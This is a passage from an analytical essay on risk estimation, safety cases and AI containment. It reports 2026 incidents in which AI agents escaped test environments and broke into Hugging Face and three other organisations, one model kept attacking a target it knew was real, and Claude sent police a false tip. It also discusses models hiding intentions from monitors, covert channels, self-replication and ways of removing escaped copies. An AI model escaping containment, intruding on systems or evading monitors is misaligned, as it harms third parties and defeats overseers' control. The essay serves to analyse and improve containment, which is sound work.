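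Allowing for mistakes in a calculation nearly always raises a very small risk. If the calculated risk is 30%, the true risk might easily be higher or lower, but a risk of one in a million has very little room below it and a great deal above. This is not a reason to avoid every action. Nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody has a reason to think that dropping it is more dangerous than holding on to it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for a machine with a known way of causing harm, because there is a reason to think that running it is more dangerous than not running it.

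The hardest number to estimate is P(X|¬A), the risk if the analysis is wrong. When it was set at 1%, the total risk was eleven times the stated figure. At 50%, the total would be about 500 times the stated figure, and at one in a million it would equal the stated figure. Ord and his colleagues admitted that people have very little idea what value to use. The formula therefore cannot be used to calculate the true risk, but it shows that a stated risk of one in a million is credible only if someone can explain why a mistake would probably be harmless.

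Physicists faced this problem when critics claimed that particle colliders might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objected that such a figure is far smaller than the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. An earlier American collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety argument. The argument had used the Earth's survival so far as evidence, but nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. The researchers repaired the argument and still found the risk tiny.

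The Geneva collider's main safety paper gave three arguments, which is a better defence than a small probability alone. It argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that if they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, both of which would be harmless, old stars would already have vanished. A mistake in one argument would not invalidate the others. But a backup argument, like a second valve, can fail for the same reason as the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. If 5% of the mistakes are shared, perhaps because both arguments rely on the same theory, that chance is about 50 times as high.

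Model error also matters for more ordinary figures. The three valves failed once in 2,300 demands. If there is a 2% chance that the designers have misunderstood the emergency, and the valves would then fail one time in four, the overall failure rate rises to about one in 180. A fourth valve would not noticeably change that rate, but a test under realistic conditions might.

### Estimates compared with what happened

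NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of Challenger in 1986, found that working engineers put it nearer one in 100. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

Two accidents are enough to settle the dispute. The chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39% if the engineers had been right. Two losses are too few to tell whether the risk per flight was one in 100 or one in 50, since they are compatible with any constant risk between roughly one in 550 and one in 20.

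The managers' figure is poor evidence against risk assessment, because it did not come from a serious risk assessment. NASA analysts later used much better data to estimate the risk at about one in ten for the earliest flights and one in 90 for the last. If the early risk was one in ten, the Shuttle had only an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. Either NASA was lucky or the later estimate is too high. Managers could easily take 24 successes as proof of safety, although that record fits a risk of one in 50 almost as well as one in 100,000.

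*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this kind of reasoning can be applied to AI even though AI has no record of comparable disasters. The engineers worried about Challenger, it argues, had no large statistical trials either and had to rely on judgement. The comparison is imperfect, since those engineers had seen damaged seals come back from earlier flights, but they were right about the launch without needing an exact probability.

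In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a nuclear reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Power reactors around the world have now run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, so at that rate we would expect one melted core. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

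Defenders of the estimate object that this comparison is unfair. Rasmussen's team studied two American plants, whereas Chernobyl had a Soviet reactor with a very different design. The three cores at Fukushima melted because of one flood, so they are closer to one accident than to three. Counting them as one leaves three accidents where we expected one. If the estimate were right, the chance of at least three would be about 8%, which is suspicious but not conclusive. American reactors alone have run for some 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown. At Rasmussen's rate, we would expect 0.25 accidents in that time, with a 22% chance of at least one.

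These objections are reasonable, but they also mean that the public can't use the estimate to judge how often reactors melt down, because it excludes foreign designs and floods that reach several reactors at once. Critics of the estimate can also add to the list of meltdowns, since fuel melted in several smaller accidents at early power reactors in the United States and Europe. A panel that reviewed the study for the NRC in 1978 could not say whether the central estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the study understated the uncertainty. That still seems the fairest judgment. The record is probably a few times worse than the estimate, and it makes a claim of one in a million for reactors in general hard to defend.

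### Whether organisations can do better

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems would keep having accidents however well people ran them. He meant systems whose parts interact in ways nobody expects and whose steps follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. He also argued that adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

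Scott Sagan, a political scientist, found a case in which a backup meant to prevent a false alarm of nuclear attack could have caused one. During the Cold War, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if its communications failed. In January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying nuclear weapons, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The weapons did not produce a nuclear explosion, but if one had, the base, its communications and the bomber could all have gone silent together, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

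Another sociologist, Lee Clarke, studied plans for disasters that organisations could not really control. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he called these plans "fantasy documents" because they mainly served to reassure people. Oil companies in Alaska had a plan for a 200,000-barrel spill in Prince William Sound, with equipment to arrive within five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989 and spilled more than that, the equipment barge was out of service and the response took over ten hours to arrive. The crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Nobody had ever cleaned up a spill of that size in such waters. According to Clarke, planners often hide this lack of experience by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar problem, such as a small spill in a harbour.

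Some dangerous organisations fail surprisingly rarely. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which they called high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, jets land on a short, moving deck among fuel, weapons and people. The crews train constantly and check one another's work, and even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt a landing. Knight Capital's staff had no such authority. Sailors use theirs often enough that their colleagues treat false alarms as routine.

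Both sides have trouble with evidence. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, complained that Perrow's categories are too vague to measure and that his theory explains few real accidents. Perrow himself did not count Chernobyl or Challenger as normal accidents. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that were already performing well, so they could not show that those organisations' habits had caused their success. Sagan tested both theories on nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear explosion, but he found so many close calls that he sided mostly with Perrow.

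The Berkeley findings and Clarke's disagree less than they seem to about whether a plan to stop a machine can be trusted. Carrier crews halt landings all the time and quickly learn what goes wrong, whereas nobody in Alaska had practised cleaning up a 200,000-barrel spill. The Berkeley findings give some reason to trust a stop that people use every week, and Clarke's give reason to doubt one that exists only in a plan, even if the same capable organisation is responsible for both.

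Risk assessment has also helped people find weaknesses before an accident, even when its estimate of the total risk was wrong. Regulators in the early 1970s worried mostly about large pipes breaking in reactors. The Rasmussen study found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. Four years later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, which amounted to a small leak, and operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water.

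In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles for NASA. They found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile damage, and identified insulation falling off the fuel tank as one of the main threats. In 2003 a piece of that insulation hit a panel on the front edge of Columbia's wing during launch, and the Shuttle broke up on its return. The analysis had identified the cause of the fatal damage but had expected the damage to be to the tiles.

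In both cases the analysts were better at ranking dangers than at calculating the overall chance of disaster. This makes sense because an omission or an optimistic assumption may lower every figure while leaving most of the order unchanged. A manager can therefore use a risk assessment with some confidence to decide which part to fix, but judging whether the whole machine is safe enough requires the overall estimate, which is the figure most vulnerable to all the errors above.

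### Safety cases

That second question is now urgent for AI developers. On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which one of the most capable AI models attempts tasks and learns from a score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that this documentation should ideally be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

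A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, explain which barriers prevent it, and give the results of attempts to break through them. Critics can challenge each step of this argument, which they couldn't do with a single probability. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that OpenAI's guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would be a very large improvement.

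By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), monitoring, and training a model to behave as intended. If one layer fails, the others should prevent or limit the harm. How well this works depends on how far the layers can fail for the same reason. OpenAI's monitors work better when a model writes out its intentions, and the company looks for evidence of good behaviour during training. A model that left its real intentions out of its written reasoning could weaken the monitoring and make the training look more successful than it was. A safety case that multiplied the layers' failure rates would repeat the mistake about the valves by treating their failures as independent, even if the machine were not looking for gaps.

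On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which was meant to find such dangers. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

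The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work. According to the review's summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The danger from the hot pipe was among them. At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft failed to read the reports carefully and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Two of the three organisations behind the safety case relied on BAE Systems to have done its work properly, so the case looked more thoroughly checked than it was.

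The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But much of that record came from different conditions. Before a Nimrod crashed in 2006, fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling in the air, and BAE Systems' predecessor had fitted the permanent equipment for that only in about 1989. The RAF had also begun to use its ageing Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s.

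Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew that the safety case existed. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that military safety cases were often long, obscure documents by outside consultants, which gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and then went unused. Auditors tended to check whether the writers had followed the procedure, not whether the argument was right. He still considered safety cases invaluable when people used them to think about risk.

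An AI developer could avoid some of this by having the engineers who run the training write the safety case, and by giving outsiders enough access and time to challenge it. The pressure to reach the conclusion that lets the work continue would be harder to remove. Haddon-Cave thought the name added to this pressure, because people who set out to write a "safety case" have already assumed that the system is safe. He wanted the ministry to use the name "risk case" instead. The government rejected the new name, though it accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a presentation by the UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator set up after the review.

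## Containment whose boundary was misjudged

A safety case's claim that a model cannot reach the internet is true only if every route out of the test environment is blocked, including any that its writers never thought of. If they block nine routes and miss a tenth, the model can still get out.

Blocking every route on a long list is hard, even when the list is complete. Suppose engineers block each route correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. They block all the routes 97% of the time if there are three, but only 74% of the time if there are thirty. An AI agent that tries one route after another will probably find any gap. If a route is missing from the list, nobody has even tried to block it, just as a fault tree includes no probability for a failure its designers left out.

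### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have known about this difficulty for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, such as a tax program whose owner should not learn the customer's income. He called the task of keeping the program from leaking that data the confinement problem. He pointed out that a program that does its job badly produces wrong answers as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

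He sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The program might leave data in storage that the program's owner can read later. It might use a legitimate channel, such as the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy and the amount could carry a coded message. Or it might use a covert channel, one never meant to carry information. For example, the program could vary how hard it makes the computer work, and another program on the same computer could detect the changes in speed.

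The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed letting the program call others that were confined themselves or trusted not to leak. The trusted programs would have to guard every channel: "It is necessary to enumerate them all and then to block each one." Some channels were easy to block. For example, the customer could fix the bill in advance, as a company does with a purchase order, so that the program could not leak information by varying it.

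The list of channels was the weak point. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His own list had only the six examples he could think of, and he treated it as complete only for the sake of argument.

He suggested limiting how fast a covert channel can carry data where closing it is impractical. At one bit a second, a channel could leak a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes. At one bit an hour, leaking the same key would take almost eleven days. The slower channel might be acceptable for an afternoon's test, but not for a system that runs all year.

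### The evolved radio

Lampson was looking for leaks, but the engineer Paul Layzell found one by accident, as he and Bird recounted in *The Evolved Radio* (2002). Layzell was designing electronic circuits with an evolutionary algorithm, a search that scores many random designs, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats the process. Each circuit consisted of ten transistors on a board of switches that a computer could set in different patterns. The computer tested every design on the real board instead of simulating it.

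Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with capacitors, but he left them out to see whether the search could find a design that worked without them. Transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, so he also rewarded designs for a strong output, even if it was only noise.

He had thought about outside interference. British mains electricity alternates at 50 cycles a second, and equipment can pick it up as a hum, so the scoring rule gave no credit for frequency to any signal at or below 60 cycles a second.

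Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays electrical signals, showed that their output was weak and its frequency jumped about. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Metal tracks on the circuit board were acting as an aerial. Each test lasted only two milliseconds, and the radio signals stayed steady long enough to earn a good score.

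The experimenters had treated the circuit as a set of transistors and switches. They had not accounted for the radio waves that filled the room, which the board could receive. Excluding the mains hum closed only one route for outside signals.

In earlier experiments, outside equipment affected circuits by routes other than radio. Some circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, because it had become part of the circuit. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. A metal enclosure would probably have blocked the radio waves, but the soldering iron seems to have acted through the electricity supply.

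A simulation would not have revealed any of this. When the researchers simulated one of the working oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated circuit did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell argued that a simulation contains only the interactions its programmer put in. A diagram used to check a boundary is limited in the same way.

The story is easy to exaggerate. Retellings such as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) focus on the radio, although half the runs produced the oscillator that Layzell wanted. The search found a connection that two specialists had overlooked just by keeping whatever scored well. Nobody was trying to contain the circuits, and the circuits had no plan to bypass anything.

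### AI tests that reached the outside world

In the AI tests that went wrong in 2026, the testers knew that the route that mattered most was a connection to the internet, but they wrongly believed they had closed it.

OpenAI (2026) had described its test environment as "highly isolated", with one permitted connection to an internal service for installing software. Its agents used an unknown flaw in that service to get out and reach Hugging Face. After OpenAI announced this on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that another company's test environment had been set up wrongly.

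Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports a third case, in which Claude, during a test on live websites, sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. In a fourth, an OpenAI agent escaped its environment during a training run in September and contacted an outside chatbot. The September date comes from a lawsuit by the state of California, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and no court has yet tested the lawsuit's claims.

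| Incident | What the testers assumed | What was so | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | The agents could reach only one internal service | A flaw in that service led to the internet | Hugging Face | About two and a half days of activity inside Hugging Face |
| Claude at three organisations, from April | The models had no internet access | A wrong setting left them connected | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | Up to three months or so |
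| Claude's tip to the police, 18 July | A few rules were enough on live websites | The rules did not forbid submitting forms | A police spam filter, then Anthropic | 72 days until Anthropic found it |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Stronger barriers would hold the agent | It reached an outside chatbot | OpenAI | Minutes to detect, two more hours to stop |

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places where they should not have been.

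#### Who noticed

Hugging Face used AI to sort through its security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the July intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not yet know which AI model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted.

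Hugging Face first tried to analyse its records of the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then switched to a freely available model on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. After the intruders moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face also changed its alarms so that a serious one would reach a staff member within minutes on any day.

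OpenAI said in July that its security team discovered the unusual activity. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be true if the team saw something odd but did not recognise it as an escape. The complaint also alleges that, in the preceding weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already left the test environment.

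Anthropic's cyber tests had been going wrong since April, and the evidence sat in its records for months before the company reviewed them. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended its cyber tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next.

Reviewing a sample of the test runs would probably have missed the incidents. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reported that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, and that the incidents occurred in six of them. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Thousands of uneventful runs are therefore weak evidence that a boundary is closed, because a model may not use an opening that exists.

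Anthropic had also mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believed this had some reason to treat a real company's computers as part of the exercise, but that does not excuse all of the behaviour. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reported that one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another recognised that its target was real and continued. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

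Containment can also fail when the belief about the connection is correct. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. The police tip was similar. Claude's instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting a form. A boundary that consists of a list of forbidden actions doesn't rule out any action missing from the list.

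#### Corrections and later disclosures

OpenAI first reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to their test. Perez notes that later investigations found the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the program that scored them worked. This difference in motive matters for predicting what agents will do, but the agents got out the same way in both accounts.

The number of known incidents has also risen. When California sued on 16 November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but, according to the complaint, had admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. These were not necessarily all successful attacks, and many may have been minor. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

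Anthropic disclosed more cases after its July report, including some in which its models submitted real government forms by mistake. It considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins. The Philadelphia police had marked the false tip as spam, so it did no apparent damage, but they called Anthropic's delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

### The containment theorem

The test environments of 2026 had faults that better engineering might have prevented. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that it is impossible in principle to contain an AI far more intelligent than people. Their argument rests on a theorem that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will cause harm.

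The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish when it runs on a given input. No procedure can do this correctly for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would finish, and finish if the procedure predicted that it would run forever, so the procedure would be wrong either way.

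Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) always finishes, and correctly determines whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if T finishes. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if T finishes on I, and false if it doesn't.
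4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. A particular system might still be containable, and someone trying to contain it needs an answer only for that system. A program that adds two numbers and stops, for example, is plainly harmless, and the theorem doesn't contradict that. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which describes powerful AI systems as uncontainable, acknowledged that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

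An answer can exist and still be very hard to find, as a puzzle discussed by Alfonseca and colleagues shows. A "busy beaver" is the simple computing machine that writes the most marks on a tape before it stops, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 nobody knew the answer even for five states, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of the machines. An online group of researchers settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This had taken decades, even though the machines are far simpler than any AI model.

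The theorem also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues required a control that blocks a program if it would do harm and allows it otherwise. Most of the difficulty comes from having to allow every harmless program. A control that blocks everything is simple to build and never lets a harmful program run. A control that allows only programs with a proof of safety is nearly as strict, but lets some useful programs run. Both will block some harmless programs, which the definition does not permit but a cautious owner might accept.

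Time limits also help. Running a program for a billion steps shows whether it finishes within a billion steps, even though no method can tell for every program whether it will ever finish. Testers who switch a system off after an hour need to predict only what it can do in that hour. That may still be difficult, but the halting problem no longer makes it impossible.

The proof itself uses containment. In its second step, T runs without harming anybody because it is cut off from the outside world. If isolation never worked, T might do harm before it finished, and the argument would fail. The theorem is about predicting what a program would do if let out, and a sealed boundary is useful because it doesn't require that prediction.

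Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Engineers already use mathematical proofs to verify restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling. They objected that a superintelligence could run any program and would take in information about the whole world, so the restrictions would make it useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. The ability to run any program proves little, since an ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory and people can still disconnect it. The loss of usefulness is a more serious objection, because a completely sealed system helps nobody, and every answer that people read and act on lets the system affect the outside world. But computability theory cannot settle how much usefulness to give up for safety.

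The theorem rules out a screen that could check every possible program, stop all the dangerous ones and never stop a safe one. Any real screen will sometimes make mistakes or fail to reach an answer, so a plan should not depend on the screen alone.

### Making a boundary easier to check

Testers cannot prove that they have thought of every route, but they can eliminate some. If they copy the software an AI agent will need into the environment before a test, they can remove the connection for installing it. The test will then fail if they forgot something the agent needs, and they will lose time. Anthropic accepted a similar drawback in the autumn when it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

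A single complicated connection can contain many routes, so counting connections is not enough. OpenAI's environment had only one permitted connection, but it ran through a large piece of third-party software. A link that can only copy files in one direction is much easier to examine than a service that answers requests.

Testers also need to check the actual settings, since a written description of the environment may be wrong. Before each test, a small program inside the environment can try to contact an outside computer that the testers control. If it succeeds, the test doesn't start. This check would probably have caught the wrong setting in Anthropic's tests, perhaps in April. It would not have caught the flaw at OpenAI, because an ordinary attempt to connect would have failed as intended. To find that sort of flaw, somebody has to attack the boundary with at least as much skill and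 persistence as the agents inside.

Checks will miss some routes out, so testers need an alarm outside the boundary, on equipment that the agents cannot alter. Such an alarm is easiest to build when the environment is supposed to be completely isolated, because any outside traffic means that something is wrong. On live websites, where an agent makes thousands of permitted connections, one false message to the police is much harder to detect.

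The alarm should also cut the connection automatically. In OpenAI's September case, according to the complaint, the run didn't stop until people intervened, two hours after the company had detected the problem. An automatic cut will sometimes interrupt a harmless test, but if an interruption costs $100,000 and an intrusion would cost $50 million, the cut is worthwhile whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 0.2%.

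Testers cannot rely on outside organisations to notice a breach. Hugging Face was a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, but two of the three organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Testers can test their own alarm by making an unauthorised connection and timing how long it stays open.

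## Disabling a system that runs in many places

Once a program has escaped and copied itself to other computers, closing the gap it escaped through no longer helps. Someone has to remove the copies, and if any one copy can make more, they have to remove all of them.

Removing every copy is far harder than removing nearly every copy. Suppose 10,000 copies are running and defenders remove each one with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. On average, ten survive. The chance that none survives is

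0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. Ten doublings multiply the survivors by 1,024, which brings them back above 10,000. If the copies double every hour, that takes ten hours. To have a 95% chance of removing every copy in one sweep, the defenders could afford to miss each copy only about five times in a million.

Defenders can sweep more than once. If they search again before the ten or so survivors have copied themselves, with the same 99.9% chance of removing each copy, they have a 99% chance of removing them all. If the survivors have doubled five times, the second sweep faces about 320 copies and has about a 73% chance of removing them all. If the survivors have doubled ten times, there are about as many copies as before the first sweep. A measure that slows copying can therefore be worthwhile even if it removes no copies.

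These figures assume that a second sweep can reach the copies the first one missed. Often it can't, because whatever kept the first sweep from reaching them also stops the second. The computer may have been off, or its owner may have ignored the warning. If five of the ten survivors are on computers like these, every later sweep will miss the same five.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers over a network. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, the worm infected up to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers within hours. It ran so many copies of itself that some computers could do nothing else, though it destroyed no files.

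Morris expected administrators to protect their computers by making them look already infected, so he had the worm install itself one time in seven even when a computer reported that it already had a copy. He underestimated how often the worm would check for an existing copy, and the duplicates overloaded the computers.

Spafford explained in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the worm loaded itself into memory and then deleted its files from the disk. Restarting a computer therefore removed the worm, but an infected neighbour could soon reinfect it. *Helminthiasis of the Internet* recounts that the worm kept reaching new sites while administrators were trying to get rid of it.

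By five the morning after the Morris worm was released, researchers at Berkeley had published the first steps for stopping it. They sent these over the internet, but many sites had disconnected to keep the worm out, which slowed the spread of the instructions. A friend of Morris's at Harvard had also sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the appeals court that later upheld Morris's conviction found that it got through too late because the network route was clogged. Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program that the worm exploited, recalled in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that disconnecting had broken "our major communications channel" and made the recovery take longer.

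Disconnecting was still a reasonable choice for each site. A clean computer off the network could not catch the worm, and many people feared that it was secretly altering files. But the sites had no way to receive the fix except over the network. A list of telephone numbers would have helped, but no organisation was responsible for security across the whole internet.

Most sites were clean after two days. According to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, the cleanup cost between $200 and $53,000 per site. The job was easier because the worm could infect only two families of computer, and because university experts ran many of the affected machines and could repair the software themselves.

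### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of ordinary Windows computers, mostly without their owners' knowledge. A month earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm used, but many people had not installed it.

Each day, infected computers looked for instructions at 250 web addresses that the worm calculated from the date. Security companies and the organisations that manage internet names worked out the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them. The worm's creators responded with a version that could generate 50,000 addresses a day, and the defenders began blocking those too. Infected computers could still pass updates to one another, but the creators made little use of this route and later abandoned the worm.

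Cutting off control of the Conficker worm did not remove it from infected computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million computers still infected six years later. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Estimates of the worm's peak vary widely, but if the peak was four million computers, the number infected had halved only about every three years. At that rate, going from a million infected computers to one would take another sixty years.

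The defenders had still achieved a lot, because a worm that receives no instructions does far less harm than one that gives criminals control of millions of computers. An AI agent, however, might not need instructions. If each copy could plan for itself, cutting communication between the copies would make them less coordinated, but each would remain dangerous.

### Welchia

In August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm began spreading through Windows computers, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, to remove it. Welchia got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's fix, and restarted the computer. Its author had also programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004.

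Welchia's author limited how long the worm would run but not how much traffic it could send. The worm searched for new computers to infect by sending out a flood of test messages, which slowed or blocked networks that Blaster had left working. It clogged the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks. Many computers were better protected afterwards, but their owners had not agreed to the changes, and nobody could recall the worm when it caused trouble.

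### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, but models have improved since then.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025; RAND, PE-A4361-1) considers a much more capable system. Vermeer assumes that it has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it threatens a catastrophe, much like the agents in the Robot Insurgency exercise that Smith and colleagues described. He looks for responses that the United States could carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, which excludes local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

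#### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion in space sends an electromagnetic pulse to the ground. The first and fastest part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength it induces 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small components connected to the wire. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly raises the pulse's peak strength.

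Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces the field about tenfold, so the same wire would pick up only 50 volts. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thought the materials and design of large computing facilities might shield them especially well. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so the pulse might damage the electricity grid more than computers in a data centre. That could still cut the AI's power, but hospitals and water companies depend on the same grid.

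Each explosion also covers less ground than one might expect. From a height below 100 kilometres, the pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. As an extreme example, Vermeer calculated how many it would take to cover a tenth of the world's land:

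0.1 × 150,000,000 km² / 100,000 km² = 150

The attacker would also have to pause between explosions, for an unknown length of time, while the atmosphere recovered. Attacking only data centres would take fewer warheads, but the attacker would have to know which ones to hit. Even if the attack disabled 90% of 10,000 copies, the remaining 1,000 could replace the losses in fewer than four doublings.

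If the United States used its nuclear arsenal to cripple the infrastructure of other nuclear powers, they would probably take the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate with their own weapons, unless it had convinced them of its reasons beforehand. Nobody can find out how well the method works without setting off a real electromagnetic pulse.

#### Shutting down the internet

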